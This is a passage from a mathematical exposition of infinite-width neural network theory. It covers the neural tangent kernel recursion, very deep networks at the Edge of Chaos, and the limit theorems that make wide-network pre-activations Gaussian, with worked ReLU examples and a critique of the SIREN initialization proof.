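where Θ_jk is the inner product of the parameter gradients of neurons j and k in layer ℓ. When the layers below are very wide, Θ_jk is close to zero for two different neurons and close to a common value Θ_ℓ for j = k. What remains is Θ_ℓ times an average of ω_ij² φ′(z_j(x)) φ′(z_j(x′)) over the neurons of layer ℓ. The new weights are independent of that layer's values, and ω_ij² has mean 1, so this average approaches E[φ′(u) φ′(v)].

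Adding the two contributions gives the recursion

Θ_{ℓ+1}(x, x′) = Θ_ℓ(x, x′) · σ_w² E[φ′(u) φ′(v)] + K_{ℓ+1}(x, x′). *(infinite width; Gaussian hypothesis: one neuron, two inputs)*

Here u and v are the jointly Gaussian pair from the covariance recursion, with variances and covariance given by K_ℓ. The recursion for Θ starts from Θ_1 = K_1, which is exact because there is no hidden layer below. Jacot and colleagues attribute K_{ℓ+1} to training the last layer and the other term to training the layers below it.

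### A ReLU example

For ReLU with σ_w² = 2 and zero biases, two orthogonal inputs of squared length n_0/2 have the identity matrix as their first-layer kernel. The slope φ′ is 1 for positive pre-activations and 0 for negative ones, so σ_w² E[φ′(u) φ′(v)] is twice the probability that u and v are both positive. For a Gaussian pair with correlation c, this equals (π − arccos c)/π, which is also the slope of the ReLU correlation map.

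| Layer ℓ | K_ℓ(x, x′) | Factor to the next layer | Θ_ℓ(x, x) | Θ_ℓ(x, x′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.318 | 0.603 | 2 | 0.318 |
| 3 | 0.494 | 0.664 | 3 | 0.686 |

For a single input, the factor is 1 and the variance stays at 1, so each layer adds 1 to the kernel's diagonal. For the two different inputs, the kernel at the third layer is 0.318 × 0.603 + 0.494 = 0.686.

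The resulting 2 × 2 matrix has eigenvalues 3.69 and 2.31. If both outputs of the three-layer network start too high by the same amount, their errors shrink like e^(−3.69t). If one starts too high and the other too low by the same amount, the errors shrink like e^(−2.31t), because each correction partly undoes the other.

### Why the kernel is deterministic, computable and constant

The NTK theory requires a kernel that does not vary between random initializations, can be computed, and barely changes during training. These properties have different causes, and only computing the kernel directly uses the Gaussian distribution of the pre-activations.

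The kernel is deterministic because of the law of large numbers. Both contributions are averages over the neurons of a layer, and if the neurons are nearly independent, these averages converge to their expected values whatever the shape of the distribution. With heavy-tailed weights, the kernel can stay random even at infinite width because a few very large terms dominate the sums.

The Gaussian hypothesis supplies the values of E[φ(u) φ(v)] and E[φ′(u) φ′(v)], which the law of large numbers does not. If the coin-toss pair replaced the Gaussian pair in the first layer of the ReLU example, Θ_2(x, x′) would be 0.5 instead of 0.32, though the kernel could still be deterministic.

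The diagonal of the kernel in the example depends less on the Gaussian hypothesis. The symmetry argument for χ₁ also applies to squared parameter gradients, so the mean of Θ_3(x, x) over random initializations is exactly 3 at every width, even without that hypothesis.

The kernel stays constant because no single neuron has to change much. The derivative of the output with respect to a last-layer weight ω_j contains the factor 1/√n, so training for a fixed time changes the weight by order 1/√n, while its initial size is about 1. Jacot and colleagues showed that hidden pre-activations, and hence the averages in the kernel, also change by order 1/√n. Their proof assumes that φ has a bounded second derivative, which excludes ReLU, though they did not think this smoothness was strictly necessary.

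The output can still change by an amount of order 1. Each of the n last-layer weights changes by about 1/√n, and this change is multiplied by another factor of 1/√n in the output, so each weight contributes about 1/n. Under gradient descent these contributions tend to have the same sign, so they add up to order 1.

Jacot and colleagues compared the kernels of four-layer ReLU networks of widths 500 and 10,000, using ten random initializations at each width. The average kernel was very similar at the two widths, but individual kernels varied more at width 500. After 200 training steps, the kernel had visibly grown at width 500 and had hardly changed at width 10,000. A network can therefore be wide enough for the infinite-width formula to give its average initial kernel accurately, but too narrow for the kernel to stay fixed during training. Ten initializations are too few to measure these differences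 precisely.

Wolinski and Arbel designed activation functions and weight distributions that keep pre-activations close to Gaussian in narrow networks. They argued that this removes the need to assume infinite width in the Edge of Chaos theory. They believed it does not do so in the NTK theory, because Gaussian pre-activations at initialization do not imply a constant kernel during training. They still expected such networks to approach the NTK regime at smaller widths, but did not test this.

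A network with one input coordinate, one hidden neuron, no biases, φ(z) = z and σ_w² = 1 confirms their point. Its output is f(x) = ω₂ω₁x, and its hidden pre-activation ω₁x is exactly Gaussian. Its kernel, Θ(x, x′) = (ω₁² + ω₂²) x x′, depends on the random initial weights and changes during training. If both weights start at 0.5 and the training input x = 1 has target 1, gradient flow raises both weights to 1. Θ(1, 1) then grows from 0.5 to 2, so training speeds up fourfold.

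### Using the same weights in both directions

In the layer-by-layer proof, each new layer's weights are independent of everything in the layers below. Schoenholz and colleagues had no such guarantee for backpropagation, so they assumed independence. In *Tensor Programs II*, Yang (2020) determined when this assumption is safe.

Yang starts from a different decomposition of the kernel. For one layer, the derivative of the output with respect to the weight W_ij is a product of a backward quantity, the derivative δ_i with respect to the pre-activation z_i, and a forward quantity, the post-activation of neuron j. The inner product of these derivatives at two inputs therefore factorizes. Adding the biases and summing over the layers gives, in the infinite-width limit,

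Θ_L(x, x′) = Σ_ℓ K_ℓ(x, x′) D_ℓ(x, x′), with D_L = 1 and D_ℓ = D_{ℓ+1} σ_w² E[φ′(u) φ′(v)].

Here D_ℓ is the inner product of the gradients backpropagated from the output to layer ℓ for the two inputs, and u and v have the covariances of layer ℓ. In the ReLU example, the three layers contribute 0, 0.19 and 0.49 to the kernel between the inputs, for the same total of 0.69.

The formula for D_ℓ also treats the forward and backward weights as independent, which Yang calls the gradient independence assumption (GIA). This ignores a dependence between W_ij and φ′(z_i) in the sum Σ_i W_ij φ′(z_i) ω_i, which carries the gradient from the last hidden layer to neuron j in the layer below, where ω_i are the output weights. Because the pre-activation z_i contains the term W_ij φ(z_j), each product W_ij φ′(z_i) has a small systematic part, roughly W_ij² φ″(z_i) φ(z_j), in addition to its random part.

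Independent output weights with mean zero give the systematic parts random signs, so the sum of those parts is smaller than the main sum by a factor of order 1/√n and vanishes in the limit. If every output weight were the same positive number, the systematic parts would generally be as large in total as the main sum, and the assumption would give the wrong kernel.

Yang turns this into a condition, the Simple GIA Check, which requires the output weights to have mean zero, be independent of all other parameters, and appear nowhere else in the network. The fully connected networks considered here satisfy it. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) write in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks* that Jacot and colleagues used gradient independence implicitly. But Jacot and colleagues' proof does not need that assumption, because it sends the widths to infinity one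 layer at a time from the bottom, and each new set of weights is independent of the network below.

Yang's method also covers architectures where induction on layers is awkward, such as recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights. It represents the forward and backward passes as a program made of matrix multiplications and functions applied to each coordinate. A general theorem gives the limit of every average the program uses. For recurrent networks, transformers and ReLU networks with batch normalization, the computed kernels agreed with simulations at widths from 64 to 8,192.

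This result applies only at initialization. *Tensor Programs IIb* (2021) extends the NTK description of training to general architectures. *Tensor Programs III* (2020) proves that the kernel at initialization has a deterministic limit even when the Simple GIA Check fails. In that case, the calculation with independent weights can give the wrong value, so convergence to a fixed kernel does not show that the calculation is correct.

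### Very deep networks and the Edge of Chaos

The NTK recursion contains the quantities of the Edge of Chaos theory. Once the variance has reached q*, the factor σ_w² E[φ′(u) φ′(v)] is the slope C′(c) of the correlation map, and for a single input it is χ₁. The recursion becomes

Θ_{ℓ+1}(x, x) = χ₁ Θ_ℓ(x, x) + q* and Θ_{ℓ+1}(x, x′) = C′(c_ℓ) Θ_ℓ(x, x′) + q* c_{ℓ+1}.

Hayou and colleagues studied how this kernel changes as depth grows, after taking the width to infinity. In the ordered phase, c tends to 1 and both equations lead to the same limit, q*/(1 − χ₁). For the earlier tanh network with χ₁ = 0.82, every entry of the kernel matrix approaches about 1.7. When all entries are equal, gradient descent changes every output by the same amount, so it cannot fit different targets for different inputs. Hayou and colleagues proved that the kernel approaches this limit exponentially fast in depth.

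They also proved that, in the chaotic phase, the kernel's entries for pairs of distinct inputs converge exponentially with depth to a constant, and concluded that the matrix becomes nearly singular there too. That conclusion does not follow for tanh, because the diagonal entries grow like χ₁^ℓ when χ₁ is above 1, so the matrix instead approaches a multiple of the identity. An infinitely wide network could then fit its training data, but training would barely change its outputs for new inputs.

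On the Edge of Chaos, the diagonal grows in proportion to the depth, as ℓq*. Between two inputs, Hayou and colleagues found that the slope C′(c_ℓ) approaches 1 like 1 − 3/ℓ for ReLU and 1 − 2/ℓ for tanh. Try a solution that grows as aℓq*. For ReLU the recursion requires

a(ℓ+1) = aℓ(1 − 3/ℓ) + 1, so a = 1/4.

The same calculation for tanh gives a = 1/3. In a very deep ReLU network, the kernel between any two distinct inputs of equal length is a quarter of its value between an input and itself, however similar the two inputs are. Training with such a kernel can fit the training data, but it adds the same correction to the network's output at every new input.

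However, the kernel approaches this limit slowly, with an error of order log(L)/L at depth L. In the ReLU example, the ratio of Θ(x, x′) to Θ(x, x) is 0.23 after three layers and 0.32 after ten, and then falls toward 0.25. At moderate depths, the kernel therefore still distinguishes similar inputs from dissimilar ones.

Hayou and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They solved the infinite-width training equations with 10,000 images, and separately trained finite networks by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. The test accuracies for fully connected ReLU networks were as follows, where 10 percent corresponds to guessing:

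| Depth | Kernel, Edge of Chaos | Kernel, ordered phase | Gradient descent, Edge of Chaos | Gradient descent, ordered phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.6% | 96.6% | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| 30 | 97.0% | about 10% | 97.6% | about 10% |
| 300 | about 10% | about 10% | 98.1% | about 10% |

The results at depth 30 match the theory, but the ordered networks were very far from the boundary, with σ_w² = 0.01 and σ_b² = 1, so the experiment does not show how close to the boundary a network must be. It also did not include the chaotic phase. At depth 300, finite networks on the Edge of Chaos learned well while the kernel failed. Hayou and colleagues concluded that the NTK regime cannot explain the performance of very deep networks.

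Residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, avoid the exponential loss. Hayou and colleagues proved that the kernel of a ReLU residual network, after rescaling, approaches its uninformative limit at the rate log(L)/L for every σ_w². Without rescaling, the kernel grows exponentially with depth, and kernel training failed at depth 30. Dividing the contribution of layer ℓ by √ℓ slowed both the growth and the convergence and raised the accuracy at depth 30 to 97 percent, but kernel training still failed at depth 300.

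### The distribution of trained outputs

The Gaussian hypothesis has another use in the NTK theory, separate from computing the kernel. The initial output f_0 depends on the random draw, so the trained output does too. Write X for the list of training inputs. When the kernel is constant, the output at any input x after time t is

f_t(x) = f_0(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (1 − e^(−Θ(X, X)t)) (f_0(X) − y). *(infinite width)*

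The random quantities on the right are the initial outputs at x and at the training inputs. The formula only multiplies them by fixed numbers and adds them, so if they are jointly Gaussian, the trained outputs at any set of inputs are too. Jacot and colleagues concluded that the outputs of an infinitely wide network remain Gaussian throughout training. Its hidden pre-activations also remain Gaussian, with their original covariance, because training changes each one by a vanishingly small amount.

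In the three-layer ReLU example, train on x_1 alone with target y, and let x_2 be a new input. The kernel ratio is 0.686/3 = 0.23, so after long training

f(x_2) = f_0(x_2) − 0.23 (f_0(x_1) − y).

The trained output at x_1 is y in every draw. At x_2 its mean over draws is 0.23y, and its variance is 1 − 2(0.23)(0.49) + 0.23² = 0.83, compared with 1 before training, so most of the variance from initialization remains. Θ determines how much of the correction at x_1 carries over to x_2, and K then gives the variance of the result.

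Yang points out that K would replace Θ if gradient descent trained only the last layer. The mean at x_2 would then be 0.49y and the variance 0.76. Conditioning the initial Gaussian process on f(x_1) = y, as in Bayesian inference, gives the same values. Training all layers generally gives a different Gaussian distribution.

Jacot and colleagues trained four-layer networks of widths 50 and 1,000 on four points on a circle and compared their outputs with the predicted distribution. The mean and spread looked close to the prediction even at width 50. However, they used only ten networks per width, too few to show whether the distribution was Gaussian.

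Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, proved a bound on the remaining difference at finite width for networks with one hidden layer, Gaussian initial weights, and a bounded, smooth activation function such as tanh or the sigmoid. They measured the difference by the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the smallest mean squared difference between a trained output and a Gaussian variable over all ways of pairing the two. For a fixed training time and input, this squared distance is at most of order log(n)/n, where n is the width of the hidden layer.

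Their proof uses the network's linear approximation around its initial parameters as an intermediate model between the network and its Gaussian limit. One step bounds the distance from the trained network to this linear model. It treats separately the rare draws in which the kernel starts far from its limit, which produce a term that grows like t⁸ but shrinks quickly with width. The other step bounds the distance from the linear model to the Gaussian process.

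Mosig García and colleagues state that the rate also holds when the training time t grows as any power of the width n. But their bound for the second step is of order (1 + t²)/n at new inputs, which stays small only while t is well below √n, so the result is best supported for fixed training times. The rate may also not be the best possible, since they cite a bound of order 1/n² for the same distance at initialization.

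In simulations with 10,000 trained sigmoid networks at each of several widths from 2 to 256, the estimated distance to the predicted Gaussian fell approximately as a power law in width. The task was very simple, with one-dimensional inputs and a single training point.

A network with one hidden layer also suits the Gaussian hypothesis, because its only hidden pre-activations are those of the first layer, which are exactly Gaussian. The error comes only from averaging over finitely many neurons and from changes during training. A similar bound for a deeper network would also have to include the error from treating its hidden pre-activations as Gaussian.

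## Limit theorems: why very wide networks are Gaussian

The Edge of Chaos and NTK theories treat pre-activations as Gaussian in every layer. Limit theorems justify this assumption for very wide networks. As the widths of the hidden layers grow without bound, the pre-activations converge in distribution to those of the Gaussian hypothesis. For a single pre-activation, this means that the probability that it falls below any given number approaches the Gaussian probability.

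All the proofs start from the fact that a pre-activation is a sum of many small random terms. They differ in how they handle the dependence between those terms, which arises in networks with two or more hidden layers.

### The first layer

Gaussian weights and biases make the first layer exactly Gaussian at every width, because a weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian.

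If the weights are not Gaussian, widening the network does not make the first-layer pre-activations Gaussian, because each is a sum of n_0 terms and n_0 stays fixed. Hanin points out that the second-layer kernel then depends on the distribution of the first-layer weights. Consider a tanh network with one input coordinate, x = 1, no biases and σ_w² = 1, whose first-layer weights, and therefore first-layer pre-activations, are 1 or −1 with equal probability. The second-layer pre-activations still become Gaussian as the first layer widens, but their variance is 0.58, whereas Gaussian first-layer weights would give 0.39.

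### One hidden layer and the central limit theorem

Write each weight above the first layer as σ_w ω/√n, where ω has mean 0 and variance 1. A second-layer pre-activation is then

z^(2)(x) = b + (1/√n) Σ_j Y_j, with Y_j = σ_w ω_j φ(z_j^(1)(x)).

The term Y_j depends on the weights and bias entering hidden neuron j and on the one weight ω_j leaving it. No two terms share a random number, so the n terms are independent. They also have the same distribution, with mean zero and variance s² = σ_w² E[φ(z^(1))²]. The central limit theorem therefore implies that (1/√n) Σ_j Y_j converges to a Gaussian variable with variance s².

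The usual proof works with the characteristic function of a random variable z, the average E[exp(itz)] as a function of the number t, where i is the imaginary unit. This function determines the distribution, and for a Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance q it equals exp(−t²q/2). For a single term of the sum, a series expansion gives

E[exp(itY/√n)] = 1 − t²s²/(2n) + terms that shrink faster than 1/n.

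Because the terms are independent, the characteristic function of their sum is the nth power of this expression, which tends to exp(−t²s²/2). Only the mean and variance of Y affect the limit, because the other features of its distribution appear only in the faster-shrinking terms, whose combined effect vanishes in the limit. Adding the Gaussian bias raises the variance to s² + σ_b², which is K_2(x, x).

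Radford Neal published this result in 1996. To extend it to several inputs, it is enough to examine weighted sums, because a theorem by Harald Cramér and Herman Wold reduces the convergence of a random vector to the convergence of every weighted sum of its coordinates. For any numbers α_1, …, α_m,

Σ_a α_a z^(2)(x_a) = (Σ_a α_a) b + (1/√n) Σ_j σ_w ω_j Σ_a α_a φ(z_j^(1)(x_a)).

The right-hand side has one independent term per hidden neuron, so the central limit theorem applies again. The limiting variance is Σ_a Σ_b α_a α_b K_2(x_a, x_b), which matches a Gaussian process with covariance kernel K_2.

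The same argument applies to weighted sums of different second-layer neurons. Two such neurons share each input φ(z_j^(1)), but this makes their contributions dependent only within term j, so the neurons are jointly Gaussian in the limit. Their covariance is zero at every width, and Lee and colleagues conclude that they are independent in the limit.

### Why deeper layers need another argument

A third-layer pre-activation is a sum over the neurons of the second layer. At finite width, those neurons share the random conditional variance Q, so the terms of the sum are dependent, although uncorrelated, and the central limit theorem for independent terms does not apply.

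An artificial example shows how the Gaussian limit could fail. Let φ(z) = z, σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0, and suppose that Q were 0.5 in half of all networks and 1.5 in the other half, at every width. In a very wide network, the average of the squared second-layer values would then be close to 0.5 or 1.5. The third-layer pre-activations would follow a mixture of a narrow Gaussian and a wide one, and adding neurons would not make that mixture Gaussian.

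Matthews and colleagues explain that if the neurons of one layer are exactly Gaussian and independent, the next layer converges to a Gaussian as the width grows. But they point out that at any finite width the neurons of a deeper layer only approximate that condition, and how quickly they approach it could affect the layers above.

Lee and colleagues avoided the difficulty by sending the widths to infinity one at a time. The width of the first hidden layer, n_1, goes to infinity first while the other widths stay fixed, which makes the n_2 neurons in the second layer independent and Gaussian. A third-layer pre-activation is then a sum of n_2 independent terms, so the ordinary central limit theorem applies as n_2 goes to infinity. The same argument then applies to each later layer. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) still presents the Gaussian limit as a layer-by-layer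 use of the central limit theorem.

In this argument each layer is infinitely wider than the one above it, while real networks often have layers of similar width. How the widths go to infinity can affect the limit. For example, n_1/(n_1 + n_2) tends to 1 if n_1 goes to infinity first, but stays at one half if the two widths are equal. Hanin calls the one-at-a-time limit somewhat unnatural and of little use for studying finite-width corrections.

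### Exchangeable neurons

Matthews and colleagues let all the widths grow together and used exchangeability instead of independence. Random variables are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. The neurons in a layer are exchangeable because they differ only in their labels.

By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite sequence is exchangeable exactly when its members are independent and identically distributed given some shared random quantity. In a network, that quantity is the set of values in the layer below. Because the theorem requires an infinite sequence, Matthews and colleagues add infinitely many extra neurons to each layer. They don't connect these neurons to the next layer, so the network's output is unchanged.

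As before, the proof reduces the problem to weighted sums, here over finitely many neurons and inputs. Apart from the biases, each weighted sum has the form (1/√n) Σ_j X_j, with exchangeable terms of mean zero. Matthews and colleagues adapted a central limit theorem from 1958 to show that this sum converges to a Gaussian variable with variance s² if three conditions hold:

- E[X_1 X_2] = 0.
- E[X_1² X_2²] tends to s⁴.
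- E|X_1|³ grows more slowly than √n.

Independent weights with mean zero guarantee the condition on E[X_1 X_2]. The condition on the squares excludes a shared random scale. In the artificial example, E[X_1² X_2²] would be the mean of Q², which is 1.25 instead of the required s⁴ = 1. The bound on the third moment prevents a few very large terms from dominating the sum. Most of the work is proving that the squares satisfy their condition in a real network. Matthews and colleagues do this by induction, starting from the layer nearest the input.

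Their theorem covers Gaussian weights and any continuous activation function, such as ReLU or tanh, that satisfies |φ(u)| ≤ A + B|u| for some constants A and B. The widths can grow at very different rates, such as n, n² and n³ in successive layers. An earlier version of the paper assumed ReLU and particular growth rates.

### A shorter proof for Gaussian weights

With Gaussian weights, deep layers do not need a central limit theorem at all. Given the values of the previous layer, a pre-activation z is exactly Gaussian with mean zero and variance Q, so its characteristic function given those values is exp(−t²Q/2). Averaging over the previous layer gives

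E[exp(itz)] = E[exp(−t²Q/2)]. *(exact at every width)*

If Q settles to a constant q as the width grows, the right-hand side tends to exp(−t²q/2), and z converges to a Gaussian variable with variance q. For several inputs, an m × m conditional covariance matrix takes the place of Q. Its entries are

Q_ab = σ_w² (1/n) Σ_j φ(z_j(x_a)) φ(z_j(x_b)) + σ_b²,

and the exponent becomes −½ Σ_a Σ_b t_a t_b Q_ab. Hanin built his proof on this identity. Lee and colleagues had sketched a similar argument in an appendix, where they treated the network as a chain of random matrices, each dependent only on the one before.

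In the unusual case where φ(z) is 1 for positive z and −1 for negative z, φ(z)² is always 1, so Q equals σ_w² + σ_b² in every network. The pre-activations for a single input are therefore exactly Gaussian in every layer, even at width 1. The pre-activations for two inputs are generally not jointly Gaussian in deeper layers, because Q_ab is still random when a and b differ.

For other activation functions, the proof needs a law of large numbers for Q. In the second layer, Q is an average of n independent terms, so the ordinary law is enough. In a ReLU network with σ_w² = 2, no biases and first-layer variance 1, each term has mean 1 and variance 5. The standard deviation of Q is therefore √(5/n), or 0.22 at width 100 and 0.022 at width 10,000.

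In the third layer, the terms of the average are dependent. Hanin splits the variance of such an average into two parts. With f(z) = σ_w² φ(z)², and with z_1 and z_2 for two neurons of the second layer,

Var(Q) = (1/n) Var(f(z_1)) + (1 − 1/n) Cov(f(z_1), f(z_2)).

The (1/n) Var(f(z_1)) term vanishes as the width grows, provided the variance of f(z_1) stays bounded. Given the second layer's Q, z_1 and z_2 are independent, and f has the same conditional mean for both. The covariance of f(z_1) and f(z_2) is therefore the variance of that conditional mean, which depends only on Q. Since Q converges to a constant as the width grows, the covariance vanishes too. The same argument applies to every later layer.

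In the ReLU example with hidden layers of widths n_1 and n_2, the variance of the third layer's Q is approximately 5/n_1 + 5/n_2. This variance tends to zero as both widths grow, in whatever order or proportion, so the conditional argument doesn't require an unrealistic network shape as the one-at-a-time argument does.

The same reasoning shows that the Gaussian average in the kernel recursion follows from the limit and needs no extra assumption. The mean of Q is σ_w² E[φ(z)²] + σ_b² at every width, where z is a pre-activation of the layer below. Once the proof has shown that z converges to a Gaussian variable with variance K_ℓ(x, x) and that its moments stay bounded as the width grows, this mean converges to K_{ℓ+1}(x, x).

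### Why neurons become independent

The conditional variance also explains how neurons in the same layer lose their dependence. For two neurons and one input, the joint characteristic function is

E[exp(i(t_1 z_1 + t_2 z_2))] = E[exp(−(t_1² + t_2²)Q/2)].

If Q is a constant q, the right-hand side is the product of exp(−t_1²q/2) and exp(−t_2²q/2), so z_1 and z_2 are independent. If Q is random, the average generally does not factorize.

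The squares of the pre-activations give a direct measure of the remaining dependence. Given Q, the neurons are independent with variance Q, so E[z_1² z_2²] = E[Q²], while each square alone has mean E[Q]. It follows that

Cov(z_1², z_2²) = Var(Q). *(exact at every width, for Gaussian weights)*

*Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (Nica and Ortmann, 2026) generalizes this relation to any combination of neurons and inputs. In the second layer of the ReLU example, the covariance of two neurons' squared pre-activations is 5/n. This is small for any one pair, but a layer contains about n²/2 pairs.

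The theorems therefore apply to a fixed number of neurons, not to a whole layer that grows with n. If all n second-layer pre-activations were independent Gaussians with variance 1, their mean square would have variance 2/n. In the ReLU example the variance is approximately 7/n, because the shared Q adds 5/n. Both variances tend to zero, but their ratio stays near 3.5 at every large width. The dependence between any two neurons thus disappears in the limit, but together these dependencies still account for about 5/7 of the variance of the layer-wide mean square.

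### Weights that are not Gaussian

Many initialization schemes draw weights from a uniform distribution. Balasubramanian and Ross (2026), in *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks*, also mention networks with two-valued weights, which are common when engineers store parameters with few bits. With either kind of weight, the pre-activations given the previous layer are sums of independent terms but are not exactly Gaussian, so the short proof needs another step.

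Hanin supplied it using a method that goes back to Jarl Waldemar Lindeberg. The method replaces the weights entering the neuron one by one with Gaussian weights of the same variance, and tracks the average of a smooth function g of the pre-activation. Each replacement changes the sum by an amount of order 1/√n. In a Taylor expansion of g, the linear and quadratic effects cancel on average because the old and new weights have the same mean and variance. This leaves a cubic effect of order n^(−3/2). After n replacements, the average of g has changed by at most order 1/√n, which vanishes in the limit. The rest of the proof is the same as for Gaussian weights.

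This theorem applies to weights with finite moments of every order and to activation functions whose derivative grows no faster than a polynomial. It therefore covers φ(z) = z², which grows too quickly for the theorem of Matthews and colleagues. Balasubramanian and Ross assume only that the hidden-layer weights have a finite moment of order slightly above four, but they require activation functions with bounded slope.

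This freedom does not extend to the biases, which Hanin assumes are Gaussian because each neuron has only one bias and its variance does not shrink with width. If every bias were σ_b or −σ_b with equal probability, the pre-activations in an infinitely wide layer would follow a mixture of two Gaussians centred at those values. The alternative is to let the bias variance tend to zero as the network widens.

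The approach also extends to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image. The width of such a network is the number of channels, or feature maps, in each layer. Bassetti and De Palma (2026), in *Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights*, prove a Gaussian limit for these networks by combining a conditional central limit theorem with a law of large numbers for exchangeable variables.

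### The conditions of the theorems

The proofs share several conditions, each with a specific role.

- The weight variance is proportional to 1/n. The n terms of a pre-activation then add up to a fixed variance, and no single term matters in the limit.
- The weights and post-activations have finite moments. Matthews and colleagues construct an activation function that turns a Gaussian variable into a Cauchy variable, which has no mean, so the averages in Q could not settle.
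- The weights are independent. If all the weights leaving a neuron shared a random variance, Balasubramanian and Ross note, the limit could be a mixture of Gaussian processes.
- The depth is fixed. In the ReLU example each additional hidden layer adds about 5/n to the variance of Q, so Q would not settle if the depth grew in proportion to the width.
- The number of inputs is finite and fixed.

These conditions are sufficient, and some can be relaxed. For example, *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) uses explicit error bounds to study cases where depth and width grow together.

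The condition on inputs matters because a Gaussian process is a random function defined at infinitely many points. Convergence at finitely many inputs does not determine what happens to the maximum of a network's output over a whole region. For example, a random function on the interval from 0 to 1 could be zero except for a spike of height 1 and width 1/n at a random position. As n grows, its values at any finite set of inputs converge to zero, but its maximum is always 1.

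Matthews and colleagues extend their theorem to countably many inputs, but their notion of convergence still does not control such maxima. Hanin rules out the spikes by showing that, with probability as close to 1 as desired, the slope of the random network function over a bounded region stays below a constant that does not depend on the width. This bound gives convergence of the whole function on that region.

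For a network with one hidden layer of width n and a polynomial activation function, *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* obtains an error bound of order √(m/n) for m inputs. If the set of inputs grows with the network, this bound is useful only when the width is large compared with the number of inputs. However, the bound on the error per input does not grow with m.

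### Networks that reuse weights

The conditional argument requires each layer's weights to be independent of the layers below. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, breaks this condition because it multiplies its hidden values by the same weight matrix at every step. By the second step, those values already depend on the matrix.

A small calculation suggests why this may be harmless in a wide network. Let W be an n × n matrix of independent Gaussian weights, and apply it twice to a fixed list of numbers x. Coordinate i of the result is

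Σ_j Σ_k W_ij W_jk x_k.

Of these n² products, only the one with j = k = i contains the same weight twice. If the coordinates of x are of order 1, this product is of order 1/n, while the whole sum is of order 1. Nonlinear activation functions make the dependence harder to follow, so a proof has to keep track of what is already known about W from earlier multiplications.

Suppose that the network has already computed g = Wh for some list of hidden values h. Given this information, W is still Gaussian, but it must satisfy the equation g = Wh. If the network next multiplies W by another list h′, the result has the same distribution as

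((h·h′)/(h·h)) g + W̃ h′_⊥,

where h′_⊥ is the part of h′ perpendicular to h, and W̃ is a fresh, independent copy of W. The reused part of the matrix reproduces a multiple of the earlier result, and the rest behaves like new weights. The coefficient is a ratio of averages over neurons, so it settles to a constant as the width grows. The two results are then jointly Gaussian in the limit, and the covariance between corresponding coordinates is σ_w² times the average of h_j h′_j.

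Yang (2019), in *Tensor Programs I*, turned this idea into a general theorem about networks written as programs, the representation he also used for the NTK. Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs*, summarize that in the limit, two matrix products have the covariance just described if they use the same matrix and zero covariance otherwise. Their proof goes through the program line by line, treating each new matrix product as Gaussian given all earlier values.

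The rule also applies to fully connected networks, since evaluating a network at two inputs uses each weight matrix twice, and there it gives the usual kernel recursion. In the infinite-width limit, the pre-activations of one neuron in a recurrent network at different time steps are generally correlated Gaussians, whereas pre-activations in different layers of a fully connected network are independent.

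Yang's theorem covers recurrent and convolutional networks, and networks with skip connections, normalization or, under suitable scaling, attention. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the broader search for such limits as checking whether each architecture has a size parameter that produces a Gaussian process when taken to infinity. This parameter is the width for a fully connected network and the number of channels for a convolutional network.

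### Why the theorems give no sufficient width

Convergence means that for every tolerance there is some width beyond which the error stays below it. A limit theorem without a convergence rate does not give that width. Errors of 1/n and 1,000,000/n both tend to zero, but at width 1000 they are 0.001 and 1000. The sufficient width can also depend on the depth, the activation function and the inputs. Nica and Ortmann therefore ask how large n has to be, and point out that the Gaussian approximation gets worse in deeper layers.

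The proofs are therefore consistent with the tests by Wolinski and Arbel. Pre-activations can converge to a Gaussian distribution as width grows and still differ detectably from one at width 1000.

Authors sometimes state such results without the limit. In *Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions*, Sitzmann, Martel and colleagues (2020) introduced SIRENs, networks that use the sine as their activation function. A SIREN represents a signal, such as an image, by mapping the coordinates of each point to the signal's value there, such as a colour. To keep the distribution of values stable from layer to layer, Sitzmann and colleagues draw the weights uniformly between −√(6/n) and √(6/n).

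According to a theorem in their supplement, if the input is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the pre-activations of every layer are standard Gaussian. The statement includes no minimum width. The proof starts with the sine of a uniform variable, which has variance 1/2. The weights have variance 2/n, so a sum of n products has variance n × (2/n) × (1/2) = 1. The sum is then Gaussian by the central limit theorem, and the proof repeats the argument for the following layers.

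This claim relies on the central limit theorem, so it is exactly true only in the limit of infinite width. Sines lie between −1 and 1, so without biases a pre-activation at finite width n cannot exceed n√(6/n) = √(6n) in magnitude, whereas a Gaussian variable is unbounded. At width 2048 the maximum is about 111, far beyond any value that would occur in practice, but at width 1 it is only 2.4.

In the main text of their paper, Sitzmann and colleagues do say that the sum converges to a normal distribution as n grows. Wolinski and Arbel object that the theorem cannot be used for practical SIRENs because it gives no rate of convergence. They add that, by a theorem of Matthews and colleagues, the claim holds for all layers in the limit. But that theorem assumes Gaussian weights. SIRENs have uniform weights, so the relevant result is Hanin's theorem, which applies to fixed inputs. Hanin's theorem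 also accounts for the dependence between neurons, which Sitzmann and colleagues ignore when they apply a central limit theorem for independent terms to every layer.

Even the infinite-width version is approximate. The proof uses the activation function sin(πz/2) and approximates the variance of its output for a standard Gaussian z as 1/2. The exact variance is (1 − e^(−π²/2))/2, or about 0.496, so the next layer has variance 0.993 instead of 1, however wide the network is.

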